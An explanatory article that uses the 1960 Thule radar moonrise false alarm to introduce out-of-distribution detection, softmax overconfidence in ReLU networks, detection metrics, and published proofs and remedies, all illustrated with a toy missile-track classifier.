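# Unfamiliar inputs and confident errors in machine-learning threat detectors

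## The 1960 moonrise alarm and the terms needed to discuss it

A machine-learning classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. Its designers collect examples, label each with the correct category, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, rather than writing the sorting rule themselves. Such programs filter mail, analyze medical scans and pick out vehicles in radar images, and they are often accurate as long as new inputs resemble the examples. Because the program can only output a category from its list, it assigns one even to a kind of input that the examples did not include. The number that accompanies the answer, which people usually read as certainty, may still be high.

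Such an error is a nuisance in a photo album, but it matters more in a threat detector, a program that takes in sensor data and labels each object hostile or harmless. Missile warning is the extreme case. The United States has never been attacked with nuclear missiles, so every alarm of such an attack has had some other cause, and engineers have no examples of a real attack to fit a detector to. They would have to use test flights and simulations. The best-known alarm with a wholly unforeseen cause occurred in October 1960, when an American radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon.

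### The alarm of 5 October 1960

The radar belonged to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of stations that the United States was building to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The fullest official account of the system is Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified study for the US Air Force's Air Defense Command, which later took over the American-run stations. According to Ray, the first station, near Thule in north-west Greenland, had four search radars, each with a reflector 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each radar sent out two flat fans of energy, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. Computers approximated an object's trajectory from its position, course and speed, and could forecast where it would land to within about 300 miles. The results went to the Colorado Springs operations centre of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence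 command.

Thule reached initial operational capability on 1 October 1960. Four days later the moon rose in front of its radars. The lower fan registered a penetration, and the upper fan did the same 20 minutes later, as the moon climbed. The echoes set off alarm level five, then the highest, at the NORAD centre. The computers produced no impact prediction, and Ray writes that the NORAD staff therefore treated the alarm as false. Engineers later devised a permanent fix that kept echoes from the moon out of the computer.

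Ray does not specify whether level five came with the first penetration or the second. The 20-minute gap between them is odd for a missile, since it is roughly half of the 33 to 46 minutes he gives for the whole flight from the Soviet Union to the United States. He does not report that anyone at NORAD used this clue.

The station was also unfinished. The plans for BMEWS included a second type of radar that would track single objects and so reduce false alarms, but money was short. The Air Force did not approve one for Thule until August 1960, and builders completed it in July 1961. The Air Force did not declare the station fit for automatic operation until 30 January 1961.

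A second official account agrees on the main points. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* was written by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues in 1975 for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon contractor. It reports that moon echoes appeared in "one of the Thule fans" and that the system misidentified them as a potential missile threat. There were no impact points, and both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers, treated the alarm as false. The two accounts differ over whether one fan or both picked up the moon. Ray's account is probably more reliable on this point because it is more detailed and cites the contractor's final report on the programme.

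### The popular version

Most people who know of the incident have heard a more alarming version. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that NORAD received signals of a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". He gives no source for the figure, but he acknowledges that accounts of what followed differ, with some describing calm checking and others a "sense of panic".

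Neither official account of the alarm contains the 99.9 percent figure, and Ray does not translate alarm level five into a probability. Somebody may once have attached such a figure to the top level, and later writers may have passed it on, but without a document showing this, the number is unsupported.

The story of a panic goes back further. In Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a magazine profile of the engineer Brainerd Holmes, "a frantic flap spread over the continent" and bombers stood ready on the runways until Holmes, woken at home in New Jersey, worked out over the telephone what the radar must have hit. Time's *Television Actuals*, a review of a television re-creation, describes officers thinking of advising Washington to retaliate. Ray records neither a bomber alert nor any talk of retaliation. Fryklund (1962) comes closer to a middle position in *4-Minute Nightmare*, a report for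 the Washington Star, writing that SAC "responded quickly" to the moon signal but stopped well short of war. His main subject, however, was another false alarm, in late 1961, when a communications failure did send armed bombers to the runways. Later writers may have confused the two incidents.

The accounts also disagree on what the radar seemed to show. Fryklund reports a single missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' 2015 fact sheet, *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, reports dozens, and the television version had more than a hundred objects. *BMEWS* (McManus 1996), the memoir of a technician at the Thule station, reports thousands of threat warnings. Ray gives no number. The fact sheet adds that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. Ray's wording is similar, but he reports an alarm level at the operations centre, not an order to the forces. The fact sheet also states that doubts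 arose about the attack because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York, which neither official account of the alarm mentions.

McManus's account calls for some caution. He worked on the tracking radar, which Thule did not have until 1961, so he probably heard the story from others. He also writes that the doors of Cheyenne Mountain were closed for several hours, although Ray places the NORAD centre of that time in a three-storey building at Ent Air Force Base. Still, one of his technical remarks is useful. He writes that the angles, speeds and frequency shifts of the moon echoes did not fit the "model algorithms" of a real threat, but there were so many echoes that they swamped the computer. That would explain how the highest alarm could go off without any predicted impacts.

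Wright and McManus both write that the designers had not thought of the moon, and the written requirement supports this part of the popular version. As Ray summarises it, the Air Force's specification of November 1957 called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but it did not list the moon. The omission is understandable because radars this powerful were new. According to *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), by the Pentagon's research directorate, ODDR&E, an echo from the moon had been remarkable only a few years before, but by April 1961 such echoes were a nuisance that operators had to screen out.

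The record supports a top-level alarm, an unforeseen cause and a quick dismissal because no impact points appeared. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on false warnings, likewise describes the report as "quickly understood to be false". The record does not support the 99.9 percent figure or the near-launch. There is still some doubt about how frightened people in the room were, because Ray wrote for the command that ran the system, Wainstein and colleagues wrote for the Defense Department and may have used the same files, and official histories seldom describe fear.

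The moon was the first of several such surprises. Ray also describes spurious reports caused by vehicles driving near the reflectors and by signal generators used in maintenance, as well as false alarms from the growing number of satellites and satellite fragments, which crossed both fans at Thule and at the second station in Alaska. In each case engineers found the cause after the event and dealt with it. They shielded the vehicles, confined the generators to screened rooms and, in July 1961, installed a modification to prevent false alarms from satellites.

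Engineers wrote the rules of the 1960 system by hand from the geometry of missile flight and fitted no part of it to examples, so the moonrise alarm is not evidence about machine learning. When that system could not complete its calculation, people could see that part of the answer was missing. A learned detector (one whose decision rule engineers have fitted to example data) normally returns a complete answer for every input. The moonrise alarm therefore raises the question of whether such a detector would output "unknown" or "attack" for an input as unforeseen as the moon.

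### A toy detector with two classes

Suppose engineers want a program that labels each radar track either "missile" or "harmless". They gather 10,000 past tracks, labeling those from missile tests "missile" and those from satellites, meteor trails and aircraft "harmless". These labeled tracks are the training data. For each track, the program receives a few measurements, such as speed, elevation and echo strength.

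The detector computes two raw numbers, called logits, from the measurements: one for "missile" and one for "harmless". In the simplest design, a logit is a weighted sum of the measurements. In a neural network, it is the output of a long chain of such sums with simple non-linear steps between them. A high logit for "missile" means the track has features that appeared with that label in the training data.

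The next step turns the logits into probabilities. Write m for the "missile" logit and h for the "harmless" logit. The softmax function, the usual choice, gives

P(missile) = e^m / (e^m + e^h)

P(harmless) = e^h / (e^m + e^h)

where e is the constant 2.718. With m = 4 and h = 1, the two exponentials are 54.6 and 2.7, and the probabilities come to 95.3 and 4.7 percent. The larger of the two is the softmax confidence. Here the detector's output would be "missile, 95 percent".

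Training changes the weights a little at a time to give the correct label a higher probability. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. For the track above, the penalty is about 0.05 if the object really is a missile and about 3 if it is a satellite. The procedure adds up the penalties over many tracks, nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. The finished weights reflect whatever differences separated missiles from harmless objects among those 10,000 tracks, and the penalty doesn't measure how the model handles any other tracks.

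Engineers then test the detector on tracks that they held back from training. These tracks came from the same radar, the same years and the same sorts of object as the training tracks. If the detector labels 99 percent of them correctly, that shows only that it works well on tracks similar to those it was trained on.

### Why there is no room for "neither"

The two probabilities always add up to one, so if P(missile) falls, P(harmless) must rise by the same amount. An analyst looking at a strange echo might think it very unlikely to be either a missile or any of the harmless objects on file, and give each a probability of 2 percent. The detector can't do this. Its lowest possible confidence is 50 percent, which occurs when the logits are equal. A familiar track on the border between the classes also produces this result, so a 50-50 output doesn't necessarily mean that the input is unfamiliar.

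A little algebra shows what goes missing. Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by e^m gives

P(missile) = 1 / (1 + e^(h − m))

so only the difference between the logits counts. The familiar missile above had logits of 4 and 1. Take an unfamiliar object whose features went with neither class, so that both its logits are very low, say −6 and −9. The difference is again 3, and the output is again "missile, 95 percent". The raw logits differed sharply between the two cases, and the softmax step threw that difference away. A gap of about 6.9 is enough for 99.9 percent, the figure in the popular story of 1960, whatever the level of the two logits.

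If the engineers have tuned the probabilities well, about 95 in 100 familiar tracks with an output of 95 percent will be missiles. This interpretation depends on the track coming from the same source as the training data, and the detector gives no separate number for whether it did.

An obvious fix is to add a third class, "other", but engineers can train it only on examples they have thought of or encountered. In 1957, those would have been meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Experiments have to determine whether training on some unfamiliar objects helps a detector handle different ones.

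### Unfamiliar inputs and ways to reject them

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source unlike the one that produced the training data. Other inputs are in-distribution. A "distribution" is the full range of inputs a source tends to produce and how often it produces each kind, not just the individual tracks in the training data. A satellite track that the detector has never processed is therefore still in-distribution if it is an ordinary satellite track.

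An input's unfamiliarity doesn't determine whether the detector labels it correctly. The detector may misjudge an ordinary meteor, which is an in-distribution input, and it may correctly label a new type of satellite "harmless". A real missile can also be out-of-distribution (OOD) if its design or flight path is new.

Researchers distinguish near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which plainly do not. For the toy detector, a scientific rocket would be near-OOD because it climbs like a weapon. In a real case from 1995, described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' fact sheet, Russian forces went on alert because a Norwegian research rocket had flight characteristics like those of a submarine-launched missile. No learned detector was involved. Static from a broken receiver would be far-OOD. Whether an input is near or far depends on the measurements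 that reach the detector, not on what the object is. No person would confuse the moon with a missile, but a pulse radar can place the moon's echo at a false, much shorter range, and a detector working from that range alone might receive quite an ordinary input.

Engineers compute an OOD score, which is meant to measure how unfamiliar an input is, and choose a threshold above which the system flags the input as unknown. The simplest score is one minus the softmax confidence. It assumes that unfamiliar inputs tend to get less confident answers. The last few paragraphs may cast doubt on that assumption, but it can be tested, and the score requires almost no extra computation.

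Two neighbouring fields are open-set recognition and anomaly detection. Open-set recognition is classification that must identify the known classes and also reject inputs from classes never seen in training. An open-set version of the toy detector would therefore have three possible answers, and its makers would be responsible for errors in all three. Anomaly detection means finding inputs that depart from a model of normal data, usually without class labels. An anomaly detector at a radar station might be fitted to years of peacetime traffic. It could well flag the moon, but it should also flag a missile attack, since both are absent from that traffic. Operators could not tell from the flag alone which of the two it was.

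### Two measures, worked by hand

Comparisons of OOD scores mainly use two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. Ten invented tracks, five in-distribution (A to E) and five OOD (F to J), are enough to compute both. Each track's OOD score is one minus its softmax confidence.

| Track | What it is | Label given | Softmax confidence | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | test missile | missile | 99% | 0.01 |
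| B | satellite | harmless | 98% | 0.02 |
| C | test missile | missile | 96% | 0.04 |
| D | satellite | harmless | 94% | 0.06 |
| E | meteor trail | harmless | 70% | 0.30 |
| F | scientific rocket | missile | 97% | 0.03 |
| G | new missile on a low path | harmless | 90% | 0.10 |
| H | interference from a truck | harmless | 80% | 0.20 |
| I | cloud of satellite fragments | missile | 60% | 0.40 |
| J | receiver fault | harmless | 55% | 0.45 |

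AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a name from early radar) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random in-distribution input. With five of each, there are 25 pairs. Track F, at 0.03, scores higher than only A and B, so it wins 2 pairs. G and H each score higher than A, B, C and D but lower than E, so they win 4 each. I and J score higher than all five. The total is 2 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 20 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 80 percent. An uninformative score would have an AUROC of 50 percent, and a perfect one would have 100 percent.

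FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95 percent of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where "positive" means "familiar" by convention. With only five familiar tracks, accepting at least 95 percent means accepting all five, which puts the threshold at 0.30. Real tests use thousands of inputs and can hit 95 percent almost exactly. At a threshold of 0.30, the system flags I and J but accepts F, G and H. It therefore accepts three of the five OOD tracks, an FPR95 of 60 percent.

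AUROC and FPR95 can change by very different amounts. Suppose the meteor trail, E, had scored 0.08 instead of 0.30. G and H would then score higher than E, raising the number of winning pairs from 20 to 22 and the AUROC from 80 to 88 percent. The threshold would drop to 0.08, F would be the only unfamiliar input below it, and the FPR95 would fall from 60 to 20 percent. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while FPR95 depends on one threshold, set by the highest-scoring familiar inputs. A warning system has to run at a single threshold, so FPR95 is closer to what its operators would experience.

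Neither number reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. A threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar tracks flags the other 5 percent. At a station with 1,000 familiar tracks a day, that means 50 needless flags a day, compared with perhaps one unfamiliar track a month. Some of those flags would be on familiar missiles, when the staff have only minutes to respond. A stricter rule for flagging would reduce the needless flags but miss more unfamiliar tracks.

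### Three outcomes for an unfamiliar input

With the threshold at 0.30, the cloud of fragments, I, is correctly flagged. The detector labeled it "missile" at 60 percent, but the flag shows the staff that this label has little basis. They still have to find out what the object is. In 1960 the missing impact prediction partly served the same purpose by giving people a reason to distrust the alarm.

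By contrast, the detector labeled track F, the scientific rocket, "missile, 97 percent", and the track's OOD score was lower than those of an ordinary satellite (D) and a test missile (C). This is silent misclassification, in which an unfamiliar input gets a known label and nothing signals that it is unfamiliar. The staff would be unable to distinguish it from a correct detection of a real missile. This is the outcome people have in mind when they worry about how a learned detector would handle a moonrise.

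Tracks G and H were both silently dismissed as harmless. The label happens to be right for H, the truck's interference, so dismissing it does no harm. G, the new missile, got the same label in the same way, with 90 percent confidence. If a learned detector at Thule had dismissed the moon like this, there would have been no alarm or investigation, and the engineers would have had no reason to suspect a gap in their training data.

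## What has been proved about confidence and about detecting unfamiliar inputs

The toy detector's silent errors came from invented numbers, but two general results are relevant to real detectors. In a common kind of neural network, confidence approaches 100 percent as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. No method of flagging unfamiliar inputs does better than chance against every possible source of them. Each result depends on conditions that a radar or infrared sensor only partly meets.

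### Why confidence grows away from the training data

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network has a non-linear step between its weighted sums that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's softmax confidence as close to 100 percent as one likes.

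The proof starts from the fact that each unit is either on, passing its number along, or off, outputting zero. The possible inputs therefore divide into regions, one for each pattern of on and off units. Within a region no unit switches, so every logit is an affine function of the measurements, meaning a weighted sum of them plus a constant. A network with n units has at most 2^n patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

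As α grows, the point αx moves along a straight line from the origin, where every measurement is zero, through the input x. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so αx cannot return to a region it has left. Because there are finitely many regions, αx eventually stays in one of them.

In that last region, each class's logit along the line has the form sα + c, with its own slope s and constant c. The gap between two logits is

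(s₁ − s₂)α + (c₁ − c₂)

which grows in proportion to α unless the slopes are equal. The softmax confidence is 1 divided by 1 plus a sum of terms e^(−gap), one for each losing class. As the gaps grow, those terms shrink to nothing and the confidence tends to one.

A network with a single measurement x is enough to work this through. Suppose engineers have rescaled x so that all training tracks lie between −1 and 1, and the two logits are

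m = 1 + ReLU(x)

h = 3 · ReLU(−x)

For positive x, the unit in the second formula is off, and the gap m − h is x + 1. At x = 1, the edge of the training data, the gap is 2 and the detector's output is "missile, 88 percent". At x = 10, the gap is 11 and the confidence is 99.998 percent. No training track gets more than 88 percent, so the detector is most confident outside its training data. At x = −10, the gap is −29 and the output is "harmless" with nearly 100 percent confidence. The theorem guarantees that one label gets nearly all the probability when an echo is sufficiently extreme, but it doesn't determine whether that label is "missile" or "harmless".

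The theorem covers any piecewise affine network, including the usual convolutional and residual image networks if they use ReLUs or a close variant and have a linear last layer. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region. If h were zero everywhere in the toy network, both logits would be constant for negative x, so the gap would stay at 1 and the confidence at 73 percent. Hein and colleagues consider such ties hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway, and they know of no way to enforce them during training. The words "almost any" exclude inputs whose direction makes the two top slopes exactly equal, which form a negligible set.

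Adjusting the output afterwards doesn't help. A common correction divides every logit by a number called the temperature, which makes the probabilities less extreme. With a temperature of 10, the toy detector reaches 88 percent at x = 19 and 99.998 percent at x = 109, so its confidence still approaches 100 percent, but at larger values of x. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because the detector gives these inputs high confidence.

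This growing confidence is a property of one family of classifiers, though a very popular one. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, an older design, each training example adds a term to the logits that shrinks with distance from the example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero and the classes get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues give a formula for a distance that guarantees this. For example, with two classes, terms that shrink as e^(−distance²) and weights that differ by at most 10 in total, each class gets a probability between 49 and 51 percent for every input more than 2.5 units from the nearest example.

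### Designs that lose confidence far away

Hein and colleagues first tried to fix the problem through training. They added noise images to the training data, searched near each one for the variant with the highest confidence, and penalized that confidence. To test this, they multiplied random noise by growing factors until a network reached 99.9 percent confidence. The training raised the median factor from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Such training can raise the factor needed to reach high confidence, but the network remains piecewise affine, so the theorem still applies.

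Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, changed the design. Alongside the classifier they fitted two density models, which estimate how thickly inputs are concentrated around any given point. One describes the familiar images and the other a huge collection of unrelated ones. Write p for the network's probability for a class, I and O for the familiar and unrelated densities at the input, and M for the number of classes. The final probability, when both sources count as equally likely in advance, is

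(p · I + O/M) / (I + O)

In a two-class detector with p at 99.9 percent, the output is 75 percent if the familiar density I equals the unrelated density O, and 50.5 percent if I is a hundredth of O. Meinke and Hein built each density from 100 bell-shaped curves because the height of such a curve is easy to calculate far from its center. If every curve in the unrelated model is wider than every curve in the familiar one, I falls faster than O with distance. Beyond a distance that engineers can compute, the output for any class then exceeds 1/M by no more than a chosen margin, where M is the number of classes.

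The same formula limits confidence throughout a ball around a chosen input. Meinke and Hein took 200 images of pure noise and computed a ball around each in which their network's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times the uniform value. They then searched the same balls for inputs that other methods rate as more familiar than a typical familiar image. With an ordinary network, they found one in every ball, on all five datasets. This is stronger evidence than an average over test images because it concerns the worst input in each ball.

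The method needs a set of examples to represent "everything else". Meinke and Hein used a collection of 80 million small images, which its makers have since withdrawn, and a radar station has no obvious equivalent. They report no loss of accuracy, but in their CIFAR-100 results the error rate was 25.9 percent, against 23.3 percent for the ordinary network. On the other four datasets the difference was 0.2 points or less. The correction also doesn't change the ranking of the classes. If the network labels a track far from the training data "missile", the corrected network still labels it "missile", with 50.5 percent confidence, and the track is treated as unknown only if someone has set a confidence threshold.

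A more direct approach is to give the detector an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. With an ordinary logit, this class may or may not get the highest probability far from the training data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, instead compute the extra logit from the squares of the network's last internal features, multiplied by positive weights. The squares grow faster than the features, so the extra logit overtakes the others. Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any network, the probability of an original class then cannot approach 100 percent as the input moves infinitely far away. For ReLU networks, under a condition like Hein's on identical rows, they prove that the extra class gets the highest probability for almost any input moved far enough out.

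How far an input must be from the training data before the extra class wins depends on the fitted weights. If the toy detector is given an extra logit of 0.1x² − 2, that logit is 8 at x = 10, while the "missile" logit is 11, so the output is still "missile, 95 percent". The extra class overtakes only beyond x = 12.4. Rashid and colleagues set their weights by training on 300,000 random images, so this method also needs examples of unfamiliar things. On noise multiplied by 10,000, it let through no unfamiliar inputs on any of five datasets (an FPR95 of zero), while the ordinary networks let through more than 99 percent. With an ordinary extra class, detectors trained on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten kinds of object, had an average FPR95 of 20 percent on the same noise over five runs, with an error margin consistent with one complete failure and four perfect runs. The new method did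 no better than an ordinary network on a near-OOD test, in which a CIFAR-100 detector was given CIFAR-10 photographs. It let through 80.5 percent of them, against 79.2 percent for the ordinary network.

The Bayesian approach needs no unfamiliar examples for its basic guarantee. Ordinary training settles on one value for each weight. A Bayesian network keeps a bell-shaped spread of plausible values and averages the answers over them. Far from the data, small differences in the weights lead to large differences in the logits, and the average becomes less extreme. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a standard approximation for two classes:

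confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = gap / √(1 + (π/8)v)

and v is the variance of the gap across the plausible weights. In the last region the gap grows in proportion to distance and v in proportion to its square, so z levels off and the confidence stays below one. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a spread on the final layer's weights is enough. Engineers can add it to a finished network without retraining, and the labels do not change.

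A confidence limit below one can still be very high. In the toy detector, confidence levels off at 83 percent if v is x², and above 99.9999 percent if v is 0.01x². Widening the assumed spread lowers the limit, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. The proof covers only the two-class case and relies on the approximation above.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) removes the ceiling by adding a random function with zero mean and a variance that grows with the cube of distance. This function is equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU units placed at ever greater distances. The denominator of z then outgrows the gap, so z tends to zero and the probability of each class tends to 1/M, for any number of classes M. The addition takes little more computation than one extra pass through the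 network, but the Bayesian averaging it builds on requires several passes. In its simplest form, the added function also changes almost nothing near the training data, because its variance there is close to zero. Applying it to the network's internal features helps. Tuning it further on noise images improves detection but makes the probabilities on familiar inputs slightly less accurate.

The table applies each design to the toy detector. The familiar density is a bell curve of width 1, and the unrelated density is a bell curve of width 3. The extra logit is 0.1x² − 2. The variance is x² for the Bayesian version and x² + 0.1x³ for the extended one. These settings are arbitrary, so the figures illustrate how the guarantees differ, not which method is better.

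| Probability of "missile" | x = 1 | x = 10 | x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | 88% | 99.998% | practically 100% |
| Two density models | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Extra class with squared features | 87% | 95% | 0% (output "unknown") |
| Bayesian weights | 84% | 85% | 83% |
| Bayesian weights, infinite features | 84% | 77% | 54% |

Only the extra class replaces the answer "missile" with a separate one. The density and infinite-feature versions give probabilities that approach 50-50, which doesn't by itself show that an input is unfamiliar.

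### No detector works against every source

A guarantee of low confidence far from the training data does not establish whether a detector can recognize unfamiliar inputs in general. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) starts from the informal premise that, without assumptions, a model's outputs on such inputs can be arbitrarily bad. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no detector can guarantee better-than-chance performance without some assumption about which sources of unfamiliar inputs matter.

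Suppose, for example, that familiar tracks come in four equally common types, and a detector gives the first two types an OOD score of 0.1 and the other two a score of 0.2. If an unfamiliar source produces only the first and third types, in equal numbers, half of its tracks score 0.1 and half score 0.2, just like the familiar tracks, so the AUROC is 50 percent. If the source produces only the first type, its tracks tie with half of the familiar tracks and score lower than the rest, so the AUROC is 25 percent. Changing the scores doesn't help, because an opponent who knows the new scores can always choose a source that concentrates on the lowest-scoring types.

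These are arguably strange sources to worry about. They count as out-of-distribution because their mix of tracks differs from the familiar mix, but every track they produce is ordinary. An operator who wants an alarm for the moon does not need one when satellites of a known type become more common. The theorem is therefore weaker than it first appears. It shows that a general claim to detect "anything unfamiliar" has no mathematical content until someone specifies which kinds of unfamiliarity count.

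### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

The natural restriction is to sources that produce inputs the familiar source never does. Detection would then be easy if engineers knew every input the familiar source could produce, since any other input would be unfamiliar. But they have only a finite sample. A speed that falls between two recorded speeds may be one that no familiar object has, or one that happened not to occur in the 10,000 tracks.

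Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a growing sample overcomes this. In their framework the training data contain only familiar inputs, while the tests contain both kinds. Write R_in for the error on familiar inputs, R_out for the error on unfamiliar ones and w for the weight on the latter. The overall error of a rule is

(1 − w) · R_in + w · R_out

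Detection is learnable if a single training procedure, given enough familiar examples, can get as close as desired to the best available rule for every pair of sources under consideration.

They show that this requires the lowest achievable overall error to equal the weighted sum of the lowest achievable separate errors, which means a single rule must be able to do nearly as well on both kinds of input as separate rules could. Overlap between the sources breaks this condition. Suppose 10 percent of familiar tracks and 20 percent of unfamiliar ones have identical measurements, and w is one half. Accepting everything makes no errors on familiar tracks, and rejecting everything makes none on unfamiliar ones, so each separate minimum is zero. But any single rule must either accept the shared tracks, which adds 10 percent to the overall error, or reject them, which adds only 5 percent and is therefore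 better. If only 2 percent of the unfamiliar tracks were in the shared range, accepting them would be better, because it would add only 1 percent. The training data look the same in both cases, so adding more cannot help determine which choice is right.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be impossible to learn even when the sources don't overlap, if the family of available rules is limited, as it is for a neural network of fixed size. They show that detection is learnable under further restrictions. For instance, it is learnable if the sources don't overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the family of rules is rich enough to include almost every way of labeling those inputs. It is also learnable for a finite list of familiar sources if, for each of them, one rule is nearly optimal against all the unfamiliar sources that might accompany it.

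Every digital sensor has finitely many possible outputs, so one of these restrictions, a finite set of possible inputs, always holds in theory. But three measurements with 256 levels each already allow 16.8 million different tracks, and a sample of 10,000 covers less than a tenth of a percent of them. A small grayscale image allows more combinations than anyone could record. A guarantee of learnability in this sense may therefore require samples far larger than any real one.

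More recent theory has been less pessimistic. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) distinguishes uniform learnability, where one sample size must suffice for all unfamiliar sources, from non-uniform learnability, where the necessary size may depend on the source. Several problems that are impossible in the uniform sense are possible in the non-uniform one. Suppose familiar values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a rule flags any input too far from the nearest recorded value. Engineers can tighten the rule as records accumulate. A few dozen records are enough to flag an input at 1.1 safely, but an input at 1.001 requires several thousand. Enough records will make an input at any fixed distance detectable, but no single sample size works for every distance. The difference between the two kinds of learnability matters less for a warning system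 than in theory, because nobody knows in advance how close the next unfamiliar input will be to the familiar ones, or whether the station has recorded enough to detect it.

A second 2025 paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, objects to the usual practice of starting from a classifier trained only to separate known classes. It argues that scores from such a classifier measure either its uncertainty among those classes or an input's distance in features that were useful for telling them apart, and that neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

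### Density depends on how engineers record the data

Another method is to estimate the density of familiar inputs, without using their classes, and flag any input where the density is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this can fail even if the estimate is exactly right, because density depends on how the data are represented.

Suppose a radar records the amplitude x of each echo on a scale from 0 to 1, and the familiar echoes have density 2x. Strong echoes are then more common than weak ones. An echo at 0.1 has a density of 0.2, one at 0.9 has a density of 1.8, and a threshold on density would flag the weak echo first. If y is another way of recording the same quantity, the rule for converting densities is

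density of y = density of x / |dy/dx|

Engineers often record power instead of amplitude, and power is proportional to the square of amplitude. With y = x², the derivative is 2x, so the density becomes 2x/2x = 1 for every echo, and a density score cannot tell them apart. With y = x³, the density is 2x/3x², or 2/(3x). The weak echo then has a density of 6.7 and the strong one 0.74, so the same threshold would flag the strong echo first. All three versions describe the same data, in which 1 percent of familiar echoes have an amplitude below 0.1, but squaring or cubing the amplitude shrinks the interval that contains them.

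Le Lan and Dinh extend this argument to inputs with any number of measurements. A suitable reversible change can make the density constant everywhere, or raise it at any chosen point. They conclude that density can identify anomalies only under an assumption about which representation is the right one. A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because the factor dy/dx cancels. But a ratio also requires assuming a density for the unfamiliar source, an assumption Zhang and colleagues showed to be unavoidable. Meinke and Hein's network uses such a ratio, and relies on its collection of unrelated images for the second density.

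*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) reports that a leading density model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images. The paper explains that the point of highest density need not be typical. For example, if 1,000 independent measurements each have a standard bell-shaped distribution, the density is highest where all of them are zero, yet almost every sample lies between 29 and 34 units from that point. The paper therefore proposes flagging inputs whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. This worked in many of the difficult cases, but the results varied drastically from one type of model to another.

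Zhang and colleagues dispute that explanation. If house numbers lay in a dense part of the CIFAR-10 source, that source would sometimes produce house numbers, and it doesn't. They think it more plausible that the models have estimated the density wrongly, and they show that even a small estimation error can be enough. This objection and the one about representation can both be true. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a better model could help, but the dependence on representation would remain however good the model became.

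### How far these proofs reach

The confidence theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, and no sensor provides them. A digital image has a darkest and a brightest possible value, and a radar receiver saturates. For this reason, Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. They tested the bounded case by scaling up random noise and clipping it to the permitted range. Ordinary networks still gave more than 95 percent confidence to between 98.7 and 99.9 percent of the clipped images, depending on the dataset. After the special training with noise, that share fell to zero for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and to 3.4 percent for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2 percent for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A limited range evidently doesn't protect a network by itself, but it gives training a finite space to cover, and the training often worked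 in that space.

Normalization can have a larger effect. If a preprocessing step rescales every input to the same total strength, x and 1,000x become identical before they reach the network, so moving outward along the theorem's line does not change the output. Layer normalization, a similar step inside the network, keeps the logits bounded, as Rashid and colleagues point out. Batch normalization does not, because it fixes its scale from the training data. The theorem does not apply to a detector with bounded logits, but the detector can still be confidently wrong, because a gap of 11 between logits is enough for 99.998 percent confidence.

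The proofs about confidence also measure distance in the space of inputs, where a very distant input may be one that no physical object would produce. The surprises that matter to a warning system can be much closer to the training data. If the radar gave the moon a false range that fell among the training data, neither the guarantees for faraway inputs nor the theorem that makes them necessary would apply. Similarly, the CIFAR-100 detectors scored perfectly on distant noise but had weak results on CIFAR-10 photographs, which look similar to those in CIFAR-100.

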